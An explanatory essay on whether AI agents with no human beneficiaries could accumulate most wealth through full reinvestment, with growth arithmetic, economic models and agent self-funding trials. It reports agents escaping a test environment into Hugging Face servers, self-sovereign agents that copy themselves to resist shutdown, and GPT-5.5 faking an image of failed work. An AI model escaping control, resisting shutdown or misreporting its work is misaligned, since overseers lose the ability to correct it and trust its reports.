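# Can AI agents with no human beneficiaries outgrow those that have them by reinvesting everything they earn?

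## The argument and its terms

An AI agent is a software system, today usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can browse the web, write code, deal with customers and pay suppliers. People and companies run such agents to make money, and they collect what the agents earn. Some lawyers, economists and computer scientists have begun to ask what would happen if no person had a claim to what an agent earned. One worry is that these agents would gradually accumulate most of the world's wealth, because nobody would take money out of them.

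Suppose two identical agents build web pages for small businesses at the same prices, and each makes a $10 profit per job. That plausible figure comes from an essay on the forum LessWrong, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, in which an agent wins a $40 job and spends $30 on calls to its language model. One agent has a human owner, who takes $6 of the profit, spends $5 on rent and groceries, and puts the remaining dollar back into the business. The other has no owner and spends the whole $10 on computing power, advertising and, in time, a second copy of itself. Each job therefore adds $10 to the ownerless agent's capital and $5 to the other's.

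The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and a *beneficiary* is a person entitled to receive or enjoy what the agent earns. The owner in the example is both, but an agent that trades for a pension fund has the fund as its principal and the pensioners as its beneficiaries. *Surplus* is what an agent earns minus what it costs to run, here $10. The *payout* is the part of the surplus that goes to the agent's owners or beneficiaries, here $6. A *leak* is any part of the surplus that somebody consumes, taxes, steals or wastes, so that it never adds to capital, here the $5 spent on rent and groceries. The *retention rate* is the share of the surplus that is reinvested, including payouts that the recipients reinvest. It is 50 per cent for the human-owned agent and 100 per cent for the ownerless one.

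Only leaks slow an agent's growth, and a payout is not necessarily a leak. If an owner withdraws all of an agent's earnings and reinvests them, the retention rate is still 100 per cent, and an ownerless rival gains no advantage from having no owner to pay. Leaks can also occur without a human. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, mentions an agent whose only goal is to parse Proust all day. Such an agent would buy computing power that its paid work doesn't need, which is consumption, just as an owner's groceries are.

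### Which agents have no human beneficiary

Four arrangements tend to go under the name of "autonomous" agents, and most of them leave people in the money.

When a company owns the agent, the company is the principal and its shareholders are the beneficiaries. They are still beneficiaries if the company pays no dividend for decades, because the retained profits raise the value of their shares, which they can sell.

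When a foundation or trust holds the agent's assets, nobody owns the surplus as a shareholder would, but the trustees must still use it for named people or for a purpose such as a hospital. Those people, or the hospital's patients, are the beneficiaries. A trust that adds its income to its capital for a century has postponed the payout to them. The closest thing to an exception would be a foundation whose only purpose was to keep the agent running, if some country's law allowed one.

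An agent that controls its own wallet is harder to classify, because "wallet" can mean several things. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in payments by AI agents, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets or payment instruments and makes transactions without a human approving each one. This includes agents with cryptocurrency wallets, accounts kept by a custodian, or payment credentials that someone has delegated to them. An agent with delegated credentials spends someone else's money, like an employee with a company card. Even an agent that alone holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money without legally owning it. Pearson writes that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that operators may still shut down the models or infrastructure the agent depends on. An agent with its own wallet can therefore still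 have human beneficiaries, depending on what its makers arranged.

Another case is an agent that has escaped its owner. Agents have already escaped control, as when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But those agents had an owner throughout. Pearson observes that Hugging Face would have had a clear target to sue, since OpenAI both made and was using the agents.

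An AI agent escaping its owner with the profits is still hypothetical. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a case in which a company called Parent, Inc. tells its patent-searching program, Orphan AI, to generate profit. The program finds some unfiled inventions, sets up its own company, sells medical software based on them and keeps the proceeds. Fagan argues that the proceeds would still go to Parent under the doctrine of accession, which also gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. Orphan AI would also have trouble setting up the company, because American corporations need human directors. If nobody can trace the agent to a maker, and it runs on a cloud provider's servers, Fagan would generally give it to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody. Under either rule, the agent ends up with an owner, provided someone finds it.

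Pearson lists several ways an agent can become "untethered", meaning that no one can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Someone may release it on purpose. Its creator may die, disappear, or be in a country beyond the reach of ordinary law. A chain of agents creating further agents can grow too long to follow, and a shell company can stand in for the real owner. This definition concerns accountability rather than who gets the money, and someone may well be collecting behind the shell company. Fagan likewise discusses owners who hide their ownership and take profits through anonymous payments to avoid tax, and for the question of growth these owners are still beneficiaries.

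That leaves two kinds of agent with no human beneficiary. The first controls its own wallet because its maker released it and kept no claim on the income. The second has escaped, and its owner cannot collect what it earns. In either case, a court might still find that someone has a legal right to the money. But as long as that person collects nothing, the right does not affect the agent's growth, so both kinds count here as *ownerless agents*.

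Argentina's government has proposed a lawful route to the same position. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents would run and which would not need human shareholders. The most autonomous format still requires a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability gives the promoter no claim on profits, so if a company of this type had no shareholders, nobody would be entitled to gain anything from it except fees. The bill had stalled, but Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported in August that the Senate had resumed debating it in committee.

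### Self-sovereign agents

The fullest description of an agent that could do without a sponsor comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper by computer scientists in Singapore and Berkeley. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without people having to take part in its operation. It has four properties. It works without real-time oversight; it obtains and spends enough to run without a fixed human sponsor; it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down; and it changes its methods when conditions change. Agents acquire these properties by degrees, which Qu and colleagues arrange in four levels:

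- **Level 1, tool-assisted.** The agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. Revoking its credentials stops it.
- **Level 2, economically self-sustained.** The agent controls funds, and its expected revenue covers its running costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, so switching off that host can stop it however much money it has.
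- **Level 3, replication-persistent.** The agent rents new machines, transfers its keys and memory to them and carries on. Its lineage lasts if new copies start up faster than others can take them down.
- **Level 4, fully self-sovereign.** The agent also tests and installs changes to its own strategies, tools and code. The developer can launch it and walk away.

The levels measure independence from human control, not who receives the income, so an agent at level 4 could send its entire surplus to a person. An independent agent also doesn't necessarily choose its own purpose. Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose developer has fixed the top-level goal, typically long-term survival or steady revenue.

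They separately describe three models for dividing income between a developer and an agent's copies. With *independent wallets*, each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer gets no money and has no control. With a *shared wallet*, all the copies pay into and draw on one fund that the developer set up. The developer profits from the whole lineage and can also stunt its growth by withdrawing money. With a *dual wallet*, each copy has a private wallet for its own operation and a second wallet that it shares with the developer. When the private balance passes a set threshold, the copy transfers a fraction of the surplus to the shared wallet.

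Strictly speaking, only independent wallets produce an ownerless agent, but the dual wallet can come close. The agent owes the developer nothing while its balance is below the threshold, so a copy that bought another copy each time its balance neared the threshold would never pay the levy. A developer who wanted the money would have to write the rule to prevent this.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and dual wallets to appear early, because those models reward the developer. They also consider the objection that developers have little reason to build a fully self-sovereign agent. They answer that the main dangers to a working agent come from platforms, which suspend accounts, throttle access and change their policies, so an agent less dependent on any one platform should earn more in the long run. This gives a profit-seeking developer a reason to give up control of the agent, but not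 the income from it. For independent wallets, they suggest that some developers may release such agents as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project began. That seems plausible, as it takes only a few enthusiasts, but it implies that ownerless agents would start out as a small minority among agents that pay somebody.

### The four premises

The argument that this minority would nonetheless overtake the rest has four premises:

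1. Ownerless agents can earn a surplus and keep it.
2. They retain a larger share of their surplus than human-owned agents do.
3. They earn as good a return on their capital, and can raise outside capital equally well.
4. Nothing outside the agents, such as law or tax, stops their growth.

Therefore their share of wealth rises without limit, which for a share means towards the whole.

An agent that relies on its own surplus grows at its retention rate multiplied by its return, so higher retention doesn't guarantee faster growth. An agent that reinvests everything at a 4 per cent return grows at 4 per cent, while one that reinvests half its surplus at 10 per cent grows at 5 per cent. Outside capital is in the third premise because most businesses don't grow from their own surplus alone. A human-owned company can sell shares, but an ownerless agent can't do so and remain ownerless, because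 the buyers would become beneficiaries. It has to borrow or do without outside capital.

A version of the idea predates language-model agents. BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* described a thought experiment by Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer, in which driverless taxis own themselves, pay for their own fuel, insurance and repairs, and pool any surplus to order new cars from a factory. A new car gives its "parents" a proportion of its profits until it has paid off what Hearn called a birth loan. David Bailey, a car-industry specialist at Aston Business School, replied that large fleets would have economies of scale in production and purchasing and would out-compete the self-owned cars. This challenges the third premise, and it would hold even if the cars reinvested all their profits.

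Hearn wanted the ownerless taxis to keep their profits low so that rides would be cheap. A taxi that gives away its surplus in low fares has little left to reinvest, so the lack of an owner doesn't guarantee accumulation. Pearson suggests, however, that among a large number of agents with different aims, those that value capital most may end up holding most of it. The second premise therefore need not be true of ownerless agents in general, as long as some of them consistently retain nearly everything they earn.

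Fagan has a separate reason to expect ownerless AI to spread. Such AI might escape tax and so undercut competitors that pay it. A human owner in hiding could save the same tax, and the saving would end if the tax authorities found a way to collect. The *reinvestment advantage* is the faster growth that comes from a higher retention rate, with everything else equal. It would remain under a tax that applied equally to both kinds of agent.

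### A smaller share is not the same as a loss

Suppose people's wealth doubles from 100 to 200 while that of ownerless agents grows from 1 to 1,000. People are then twice as rich, but their share of the total falls from 99 per cent to 17 per cent. The essay *the moral argument for giving ais autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for such a decline, in which humanity loses much of its relative wealth and influence without violence or destruction. The decline is still a reason for concern, because wealth buys political power. But the four premises, even if all are true, establish only that people's share of wealth falls.

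People would become poorer in absolute terms only if something else happened, for example if agents outbid them for land or energy, or if production turned away from human wants altogether. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, summarise a model of the second case by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Machines that tend to multiply faster take over, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on those machines not being perfectly distinguishable from well-behaved ones, which the premises above do not assume.

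### What a fair historical test needs

Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, so evidence about accumulation over generations has to come from human institutions. Most of these are poor tests. A suitable institution should be permanent, because a modest difference in growth can take decades to show and because death and inheritance break up private fortunes. It should have no owner who can sell it or demand a dividend. It should also retain most of its income, since even a very old institution can't show the effects of reinvestment if it spends everything it receives. It also helps to compare it with rivals from the same period that had owners, and to count the institutions that failed as well as the rich ones that survived.

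Few candidates meet all three conditions. An ordinary company can last indefinitely and reinvest its profits, but shareholders own it. A charitable foundation has no owner, but it exists to spend money. An accumulating trust retains nearly everything, but only until it must pay someone. Monasteries come closer, and the growth of monastic estates worried rulers enough that they passed mortmain laws, which restricted landholding by institutions that could last indefinitely.

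Every past institution had some human beneficiaries. Monks had to eat, stewards and trustees took fees, and the heirs of a trust were waiting for the money. History therefore lets us compare institutions that paid out little to people with those that paid out a lot, but it has no case of a surplus to which no human had any claim. Human beneficiaries also brought in income. People gave land to monasteries in the hope of prayers for their souls, and it is hard to see why anyone would make such a gift to an agent that builds web pages.

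## How fast a difference in reinvestment changes shares of wealth

How quickly ownerless agents could gain on human-owned ones depends on how much people take out and on what the remaining capital earns. Capital grows at its return, *r*, times the retention rate, *s*, and the ratio between two holders' fortunes changes at roughly the difference between their growth rates. (To be exact, each year multiplies the ratio by one plus the faster rate, divided by one plus the slower rate.)

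Suppose ownerless agents start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and people hold the other 99 per cent through agents they own. All capital earns 10 per cent a year. The ownerless agents reinvest everything, so their wealth grows at 10 per cent a year, while people spend a fifth of their income, so theirs grows at 8 per cent. The ratio of the ownerless agents' wealth to people's wealth is therefore multiplied by 1.10/1.08 each year, a rise of about 1.85 per cent. It has to rise 99-fold for the two to be equal, which takes about 250 years.

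The ownerless agents' share of wealth grows slowly at first, reaching 6 per cent after a century, half after 250 years and 99 per cent after 500. Starting with a hundredth as much wealth, 0.01 per cent of the total, would only double the time they take to reach half, to about 500 years.

These figures are not a forecast. Growth at 8 per cent for 250 years would make people more than 200 million times richer, and it is hard to believe any economy could keep that up. The time to parity also depends on the rate of return. If people still spend a fifth of their income, a 4 per cent return makes the growth rates differ by only 0.8 percentage points, and parity takes almost 600 years. At a 100 per cent return, the ownerless agents' capital doubles every year while people's grows by 80 per cent, and parity takes about 44 years.

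### Spending as a share of wealth

The 44-year figure assumes that people spend far more when returns are high. Someone with $1 million earns $100,000 a year at a 10 per cent return and spends $20,000 of it. At a 100 per cent return, the same person earns $1 million and spends $200,000. People might well do that, but they might instead keep spending 2 per cent of their wealth each year. Their wealth would then grow at 98 per cent a year, and the ownerless agents would need about 457 years to catch up.

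| Return on capital | What people spend each year | Growth of people's wealth | Years until ownerless agents hold half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | a fifth of income (0.8% of wealth) | 3.2% | 595 |
| 10% | a fifth of income (2% of wealth) | 8% | 250 |
| 100% | a fifth of income (20% of wealth) | 80% | 44 |
| 100% | a fiftieth of income (2% of wealth) | 98% | 457 |

If people spend a share *c* of their wealth each year, their wealth grows at *r* − *c*. The wealth of a rival that spends nothing grows at *r*, so the gap is *c* whatever the return. Spending is therefore more useful to measure as a share of wealth than as a share of income, because the gap created by spending a fifth of income depends on the return. If people spent continuously through the year, the wait in this example would be 4.6 divided by *c* for any return, or 230 years when *c* is 2 per cent. The table has a longer wait at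 a 100 per cent return because people there spend 2 per cent of what they had in January, which is only about 1 per cent of what they have by December.

American law typically requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that this minimum would be close to meaningless if returns were many times higher than 5 per cent. That is true of absolute growth, since a foundation that earned 100 per cent a year could pay out 5 per cent and still almost double. But it would grow more slowly than a rival that earned the same return and paid out nothing. If every human owner spent 5 per cent of their wealth a year at that return, the ownerless agents would be as wealthy as the human owners in about 180 years.

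A 100 per cent return may also overstate how much richer the owner becomes if it counts machines rather than their value. In a 2026 discussion that Patel hosted with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell imagined a robot that turns into a hundred robots within a year while the price of robots falls very fast. The total value of the robots may then grow only modestly. If a stock of machines doubles in a year and each machine loses 45 per cent of its price, the owner is 10 per cent richer. If people spend a fifth of that gain, parity is again 250 years away.

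### When a better return makes up for spending

All of these figures give people and ownerless agents the same return. If people retain a share *s* of their income and the ownerless agents retain everything, people keep pace when

*people's return* = *ownerless agents' return* ÷ *s*.

With *s* at 80 per cent and the ownerless agents earning 10 per cent, people break even at a return of 12.5 per cent. If they instead spend a fixed 2 per cent of their wealth, they need only 12 per cent, because the break-even return is then the agents' return plus *c*. This 2-point gap is relatively small when returns are very high. For example, if the agents earn 100 per cent, people need 102 per cent.

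Equal returns keep shares of wealth fixed only among people who also save equally. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* sets out an argument based on equal returns, in which everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's capital will grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth will stay roughly fixed. Trammell's list of what it would take for income inequality to stop widening after full automation includes equal saving rates, equal tax rates and an absence of shocks to wealth, as well as equal returns.

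Trammell doubts that returns would be equal. Some investments carry fixed costs that only a large investor can spread, and private companies, which often grow fastest, take money mainly from large investors. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Ownerless agents that began with 1 per cent of wealth, scattered over many small wallets, would therefore earn lower returns. They could pool their money, and if they ever became the larger investors, they would have the advantage. Until then, in the 10 per cent example, returns two percentage points lower would cancel everything they gained by reinvesting.

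An agent may also get back some of what it gives to people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lineages of AI systems that suffer shocks and then need restoring. A lineage can spend part of its yield on a service to humans, who then restore it ahead of others, or it can invest in its own capacity to recover. Under some conditions, the lineage grows fastest if it spends something on people, which makes that spending closer to insurance than to a leak from reinvestment. The spending becomes less worthwhile as the lineage gets better at recovering alone, and also as the number of AI systems grows, because a fixed human capacity to help is divided among more of them.

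### Setting money aside once

People can pay for their consumption from a separate fund and reinvest all their other income. At a 10 per cent return, a fifth of the first year's income from their initial 99 units of wealth is 1.98 units. A fund of 19.8 units would yield that amount every year for ever. The other 79.2 units, with all their income reinvested, would grow at 10 per cent a year, as fast as the ownerless agents' single unit. People's share of all wealth would fall from 99 per cent towards 98.75 per cent, but no lower. If they instead spent a fifth of their income every year, their share would fall to half in 250 years and keep falling.

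Their consumption never rises, however, whereas under the yearly payout it grows by 8 per cent a year along with their wealth. A larger fund can finance some growth. To start at 1.98 units and have consumption rise by *g* a year, people need a fund of 1.98 ÷ (*r* − *g*). Growth of 2 per cent a year takes 24.75 units, a quarter of their wealth, and their share settles at about 98.7 per cent. Growth of 5 per cent takes 39.6 units, and their share settles at about 98.3 per cent. As *g* approaches the return, the necessary fund exceeds their total wealth. So people can have rising consumption for ever and still keep almost their whole share of wealth, as long as they don't need consumption to grow as fast as capital.

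This plan requires each future generation to control an ever larger stock of capital without spending it. If one generation spent the stock, its descendants would permanently lose their share. Trammell expects full automation to increase demand for what he calls "commitment technology", such as family trusts that leave wealth to descendants without the right to spend it quickly. A rising population would also raise the required *g*, since the fund would have more people to support.

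### Income from outside capital

People have so far lived entirely on the returns to capital, but most people today live mainly on wages, and many receive pensions or benefits. Call this outside income *w* and people's capital *K*, and suppose they save the same share *s* of everything they receive. Their capital then grows at *s*(*r* + *w*/*K*). Ownerless agents still grow at *r*. People hold their share when the two rates are equal, which happens when

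*w*/*K* = *r*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

At a 10 per cent return and a saving rate of 80 per cent, *w* has to be 2.5 per cent of capital. Someone with $1 million would need $25,000 a year in wages or benefits on top of $100,000 in returns. They would save 80 per cent of the $125,000 total, or $100,000, so their capital would grow at the full 10 per cent while they spent $25,000.

Equivalently, people keep their share of wealth if their saving rate equals the fraction of their income that comes from capital. Trammell puts capital's historical share of income in developed countries at between 20 and 40 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, a population can keep up with agents that spend nothing by saving 30 per cent of its total income, which is a high rate but far less than everything it earns.

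Automation would make the condition harder to meet. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that capital's share of income will approach 100 per cent in the long run, and the saving rate that people need would then approach 100 per cent too. Benefits could replace wages, but *w* has to grow as fast as *K*, so even a generous fixed pension would eventually become negligible relative to *K*. The same paper concludes that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) can last only if governments tie it to total capital income, and that capital owners would have reason to lobby for slower growth in the payment. Benefits add to the income of people as a group only if the money comes from outside the group, for example from a tax on ownerless agents.

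### When accumulation changes the return

The arithmetic so far leaves out the effect of saving on the return. If one group saves much more than everyone else, it adds to the stock of capital, and the extra capital may lower the return for everyone. Several economists have worked out how much of the capital each group owns once the return has adjusted.

Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by guessing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980) confirmed a version of this guess in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. Becker's households live forever, work for wages and own capital, and each has a fixed degree of impatience, which is the return it requires to put off spending. No household can borrow against its future wages. The model has exactly one steady state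 with any capital, in which the most patient household owns all of it and the others spend exactly their wages.

Suppose the most patient household will save only if capital earns at least 3 per cent after depreciation, and the others require 5. The patient household keeps adding to its capital while the return is above 3 per cent, and each addition lowers the return. Once the return falls below 5 per cent, the others begin spending their capital, and they have none left by the time it reaches 3. In the steady state that follows, even the patient household saves nothing more and consumes all of its net income. It owns all the capital because it kept saving at returns too low for the others.

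Becker's result describes a possible steady state but doesn't show that the economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does if time is continuous: after some finite date, the most patient household owns all the capital and keeps it. Other economists have found exceptions when time moves in discrete steps, as in Becker's model. In one, the less patient households never run out of capital permanently, and in another, the most patient household's own capital repeatedly falls to zero. The strong form of the conclusion therefore depends on a seemingly minor choice about how to model time, as well as on competitive markets, on every household foreseeing all future wages and returns, and on a single household being more patient than all the rest.

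An agent that reinvests everything is more patient than any household in Becker's model, since even the most patient household there wants to consume. If added to the model, the agent would accumulate capital until the net return fell to zero, and no household with any impatience would keep capital. People would own nothing, but they would earn higher wages than before, because more capital raises wages in this model.

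Advanced AI threatens the rise in wages. Trammell argues that capital has historically been productive only in combination with labour, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. Accumulating capital therefore lowered returns and raised wages, which kept inequality from compounding. If robots can do all the work, more capital no longer makes human labour scarce, so returns don't fall and wages don't rise. People who had sold their capital expecting to live on wages would have little to live on. Even without automation, these people depend on a limit on borrowing to protect them. Mitra and Sorger report a 1982 result by Truman Bewley that when households can borrow freely, the consumption of all but the most patient falls to zero in finite time. The others have in effect pledged their future wages to pay for earlier spending.

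Fixed impatience is a strong assumption about people, and Imas disputed it in the discussion with Patel. Imas argued that people usually accumulate wealth for status or for what it can buy, that they eventually have enough, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that a few people never seem to have enough, and that they haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas had no answer to this version of the argument, which needs only a few exceptions. An ownerless agent would have no heirs, so it could be such an exception if its goal stayed the same for centuries.

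Pasinetti (1962), in *Rate of Profit and Income Distribution*, reached a result that is much kinder to people who save little. The starting point was a model by Nicholas Kaldor in which workers and capitalists save different shares of their incomes. As *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) explains, Pasinetti extended it to let workers who save accumulate capital and receive profits on it. The capitalists in the model live on profits alone, so their capital grows at the return multiplied by their saving rate. In a steady state nobody's share of wealth is changing, so their capital must be growing as fast as the whole economy. It follows that

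*return on capital* = *growth rate of the economy* ÷ *capitalists' saving rate*.

If the economy grows at 3 per cent and capitalists save 60 per cent of their profits, capital earns 5 per cent. Neither the workers' saving rate nor the technology appears in the formula. This formula is the growth rule from the start of the section, except that here the economy's growth is fixed and the return adjusts to it.

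If ownerless agents that save everything take the capitalists' place, the return falls to 3 per cent and the agents grow no faster than the economy. People keep a constant share of the capital because they can save out of wages. The size of that share depends on how much of the economy's income is profit and on how much people save. If profits are 30 per cent of income, people end up with about 26 per cent of the capital if they save 10 per cent of their income, and 58 per cent if they save 20 per cent. If they save more than 30 per cent, their capital outgrows the agents', and the agents' share falls towards zero even though the agents save everything. Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani drew attention to this reversal in 1966, and the encyclopedia entry *Pasinetti Paradox* describes the two possible outcomes on either side of a threshold in workers' saving.

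Pasinetti's result assumes full employment, fixed saving rates, the same return for both groups, and a growth rate set outside the model, usually by growth in the workforce and its productivity. This last assumption limits how fast the agents can grow. If machines can build and run more machines without workers, faster saving can make the whole economy grow faster, and the return need not fall to match a fixed growth rate. How income is divided between wages and profits matters just as much. If profits rise from 30 to 90 per cent of income, people who save a tenth of their income end up with just over 1 per cent of the capital instead of 26 per cent.

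### Saving less but investing better

In the models of Becker and Pasinetti, everyone's capital earns the same return. Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked in 1992 what happens when investors also differ in how well they invest. Each trader in their model has a rule for how much of its wealth to save and a rule for how to divide those savings among assets, and the traders' own demand sets the prices. According to Blume and Easley's summary in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), the trader whose rules give the highest expected growth in its share of wealth eventually owns everything. A trader is sure to have the highest expected growth if nobody saves a larger fraction of their wealth and it divides its savings according to the true probabilities of what will happen.

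*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a simple market in which one asset pays out if event A happens and another if event B happens. Each trader divides its savings between the assets in proportion to the probability it gives each event. A trader who gives A a higher probability than a rival gains on the rival when A happens and falls behind when B happens. Over many rounds, the trader with more accurate beliefs ends up wealthier than the rival, at a speed that depends on how far the rival's beliefs are from the truth.

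To see how this trades off against saving, suppose A's true probability is 60 per cent. An ownerless agent saves all its wealth each round but thinks A and B are equally likely. A human-owned agent knows the true odds, but its owner spends 2 per cent of the agent's wealth each round. The ownerless agent's error costs it 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 2 per cent of its relative wealth per round. The owner's spending costs the other agent almost the same amount, so neither gains on the other in the long run. If the ownerless agent instead put A's probability at 45 per cent, it would lose ground to the human-owned agent.

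Risk-taking also matters, because a holder that reinvests everything in one gamble after another will sooner or later lose everything. Under simple conditions, investors maximise long-run growth by following the Kelly rule, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth and so never staking their whole fortune on an uncertain bet. Trammell notes that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule are almost certain to end up with nearly all the wealth. An AI agent with favourable odds and no owner to pay could therefore still fail to gain most of the wealth if it bet too aggressively.

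The 1992 result applies to traders who follow fixed rules. When traders instead choose how much to save according to their preferences, accurate investors reliably win only if they are as patient as their rivals, total resources stay within fixed bounds, and markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy an asset that pays out in any circumstance they care about. In an economy that grows fast enough, survival also depends on the shape of people's preferences, which affects how willing they are to put off consumption. Where markets are incomplete, overoptimistic traders can push asset prices so high that better-informed traders sensibly consume more now and then disappear from the market. An economy full of AI agents might well grow fast, and markets are incomplete partly because most investors can't buy into some private companies.

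Paying dividends can also make a firm more likely to fail. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners decide how much of a firm's random earnings to withdraw as dividends. The best policy for the owners caps the firm's reserves, so a long enough run of bad years will bankrupt it. Firms that follow this policy almost surely fail eventually, while firms that retain more have some chance of surviving forever. An ownerless agent pays no dividends, so it could build reserves without a cap, which would help it survive even if its average return were no better than anyone else's.

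## Whether an agent without an owner can earn a surplus and keep it

An agent can reinvest only what it earns beyond its costs, and only if nobody takes the money first. Qu and colleagues give a condition for an agent to pay its own way over some period, such as a week:

*expected revenue* ≥ *inference* + *tools* + *cloud* + *transactions* + *retries*.

Inference is the cost of running the language model. Tools are the outside software and services the agent pays for, cloud is rented computers and storage, transactions are payment fees, and retries are money spent on failed attempts. An agent that only just meets the condition survives but has no surplus to reinvest.

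### The accounts of a freelance agent

The Remote Labor Index gives rough figures for one plausible business, freelancing. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The average project therefore took a person about 25 hours and paid about $583.

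In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the best score when the test came out in October 2025. Agents have since improved a great deal. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for the version released in November.

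Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 attempts 100 projects at the average price, and clients pay only for work that meets the test's standard. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, so assume the agent spends that much on inference each time. The other costs are guesses: $10 per project for cloud computing, $5 for tools, and 5 per cent of revenue for payment fees.

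| Item | Amount per 100 projects |
|---|---|
| Revenue from the 41.3 per cent that succeed | $24,100 |
| Inference on successful projects | $6,200 |
| Retries (inference on failed projects) | $8,800 |
| Cloud | $1,000 |
| Tools | $500 |
| Transactions | $1,200 |
| **Surplus** | **$6,400** |

At these costs, the agent would break even if it completed about 30 per cent of projects. Fable 5, at 15.8 per cent, would have lost about $7,700 on the same projects, and an agent at 2.5 per cent would have lost about $15,100. A cheaper model needs fewer successes to break even. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 per cent of projects, which works out at $49 of revenue per attempt, against at most $50 spent on inference.

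An agent that can complete projects may still not make a profit. The test gives the agent a brief and files, but a business has to find its own clients. Our agent would disappoint 59 of its 100 clients, and a freelancer with that record would soon struggle to attract more. Prices could also fall. Pearson points out that an advantage disappears once every agent has it, because competing agents drive down the price of their work and drive up the cost of computing power. If clients paid 28 per cent less, the surplus in the table would disappear.

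The agent could do much better by turning down the projects it was going to fail, and with perfect foresight its surplus would be about $16,100. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or for part of the time. But agents have been poor judges of this kind of work. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a picture of it. Choosing short jobs wouldn't help either, because success rates on the test were no higher for projects that took people less time.

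A surplus of $6,400 on spending of $17,700 is a 36 per cent return, and the agent could earn it again as soon as it found another hundred clients. If it did so every week, its capital would grow far faster than in any case in the previous section. A shortage of clients would limit its growth long before a shortage of capital did.

### Agents that had to pay their own way

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to make agents support themselves. Starting in late March 2026, the researchers gave six agents internet access and a fixed balance of $600 each. Every call to a language model reduced the balance, and an agent that reached zero would stop. None earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid each agent an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on the 85th day, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays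 by an agent called sami. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside tasks the researchers assigned.

The agents failed despite a good deal of help. People created the agents' accounts, repaired faults and built features the agents requested. The researchers had also deleted a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and the conditions in which they had to earn money. Early on, the software woke an agent every five minutes, so the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. Even after improvements, models that were good at solving assigned problems were much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. Websites also required phone numbers and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots.

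Sami listed these obstacles in a blog post by samiopenlife, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. The programming site dev.to had banned its account, and a Japanese equivalent had suspended another. One marketplace for AI agents had rejected all its bids, and it had found no jobs on a second. The totals in the post's title are less reliable. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30, so it looks like a budget rather than a record of spending, and it doesn't match the $15 allowance. The $50 came from building a bot for a client in the second week, and Masumori and colleagues evidently don't count it as income the agent earned on its own.

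The six agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, from a time when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent. An agent built on a December 2026 model would probably find and complete more paid work. A better model might not help an agent whose account has been banned, unless it were better at passing for a person.

Other trials are much less well documented. In February 2026 a developer called Sigil announced the Automaton, describing it as "the first AI that earns its existence". It pays for its own computing, switches to a cheaper model when its balance is low, and stops running when the balance reaches zero. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, notes that each scheduled wake-up to look for work costs money. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Fortune Cat, reports that an agent on Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, had about $7.61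 in credits after more than 230 hours. The balance doesn't show whether the agent earned that money or started with it.

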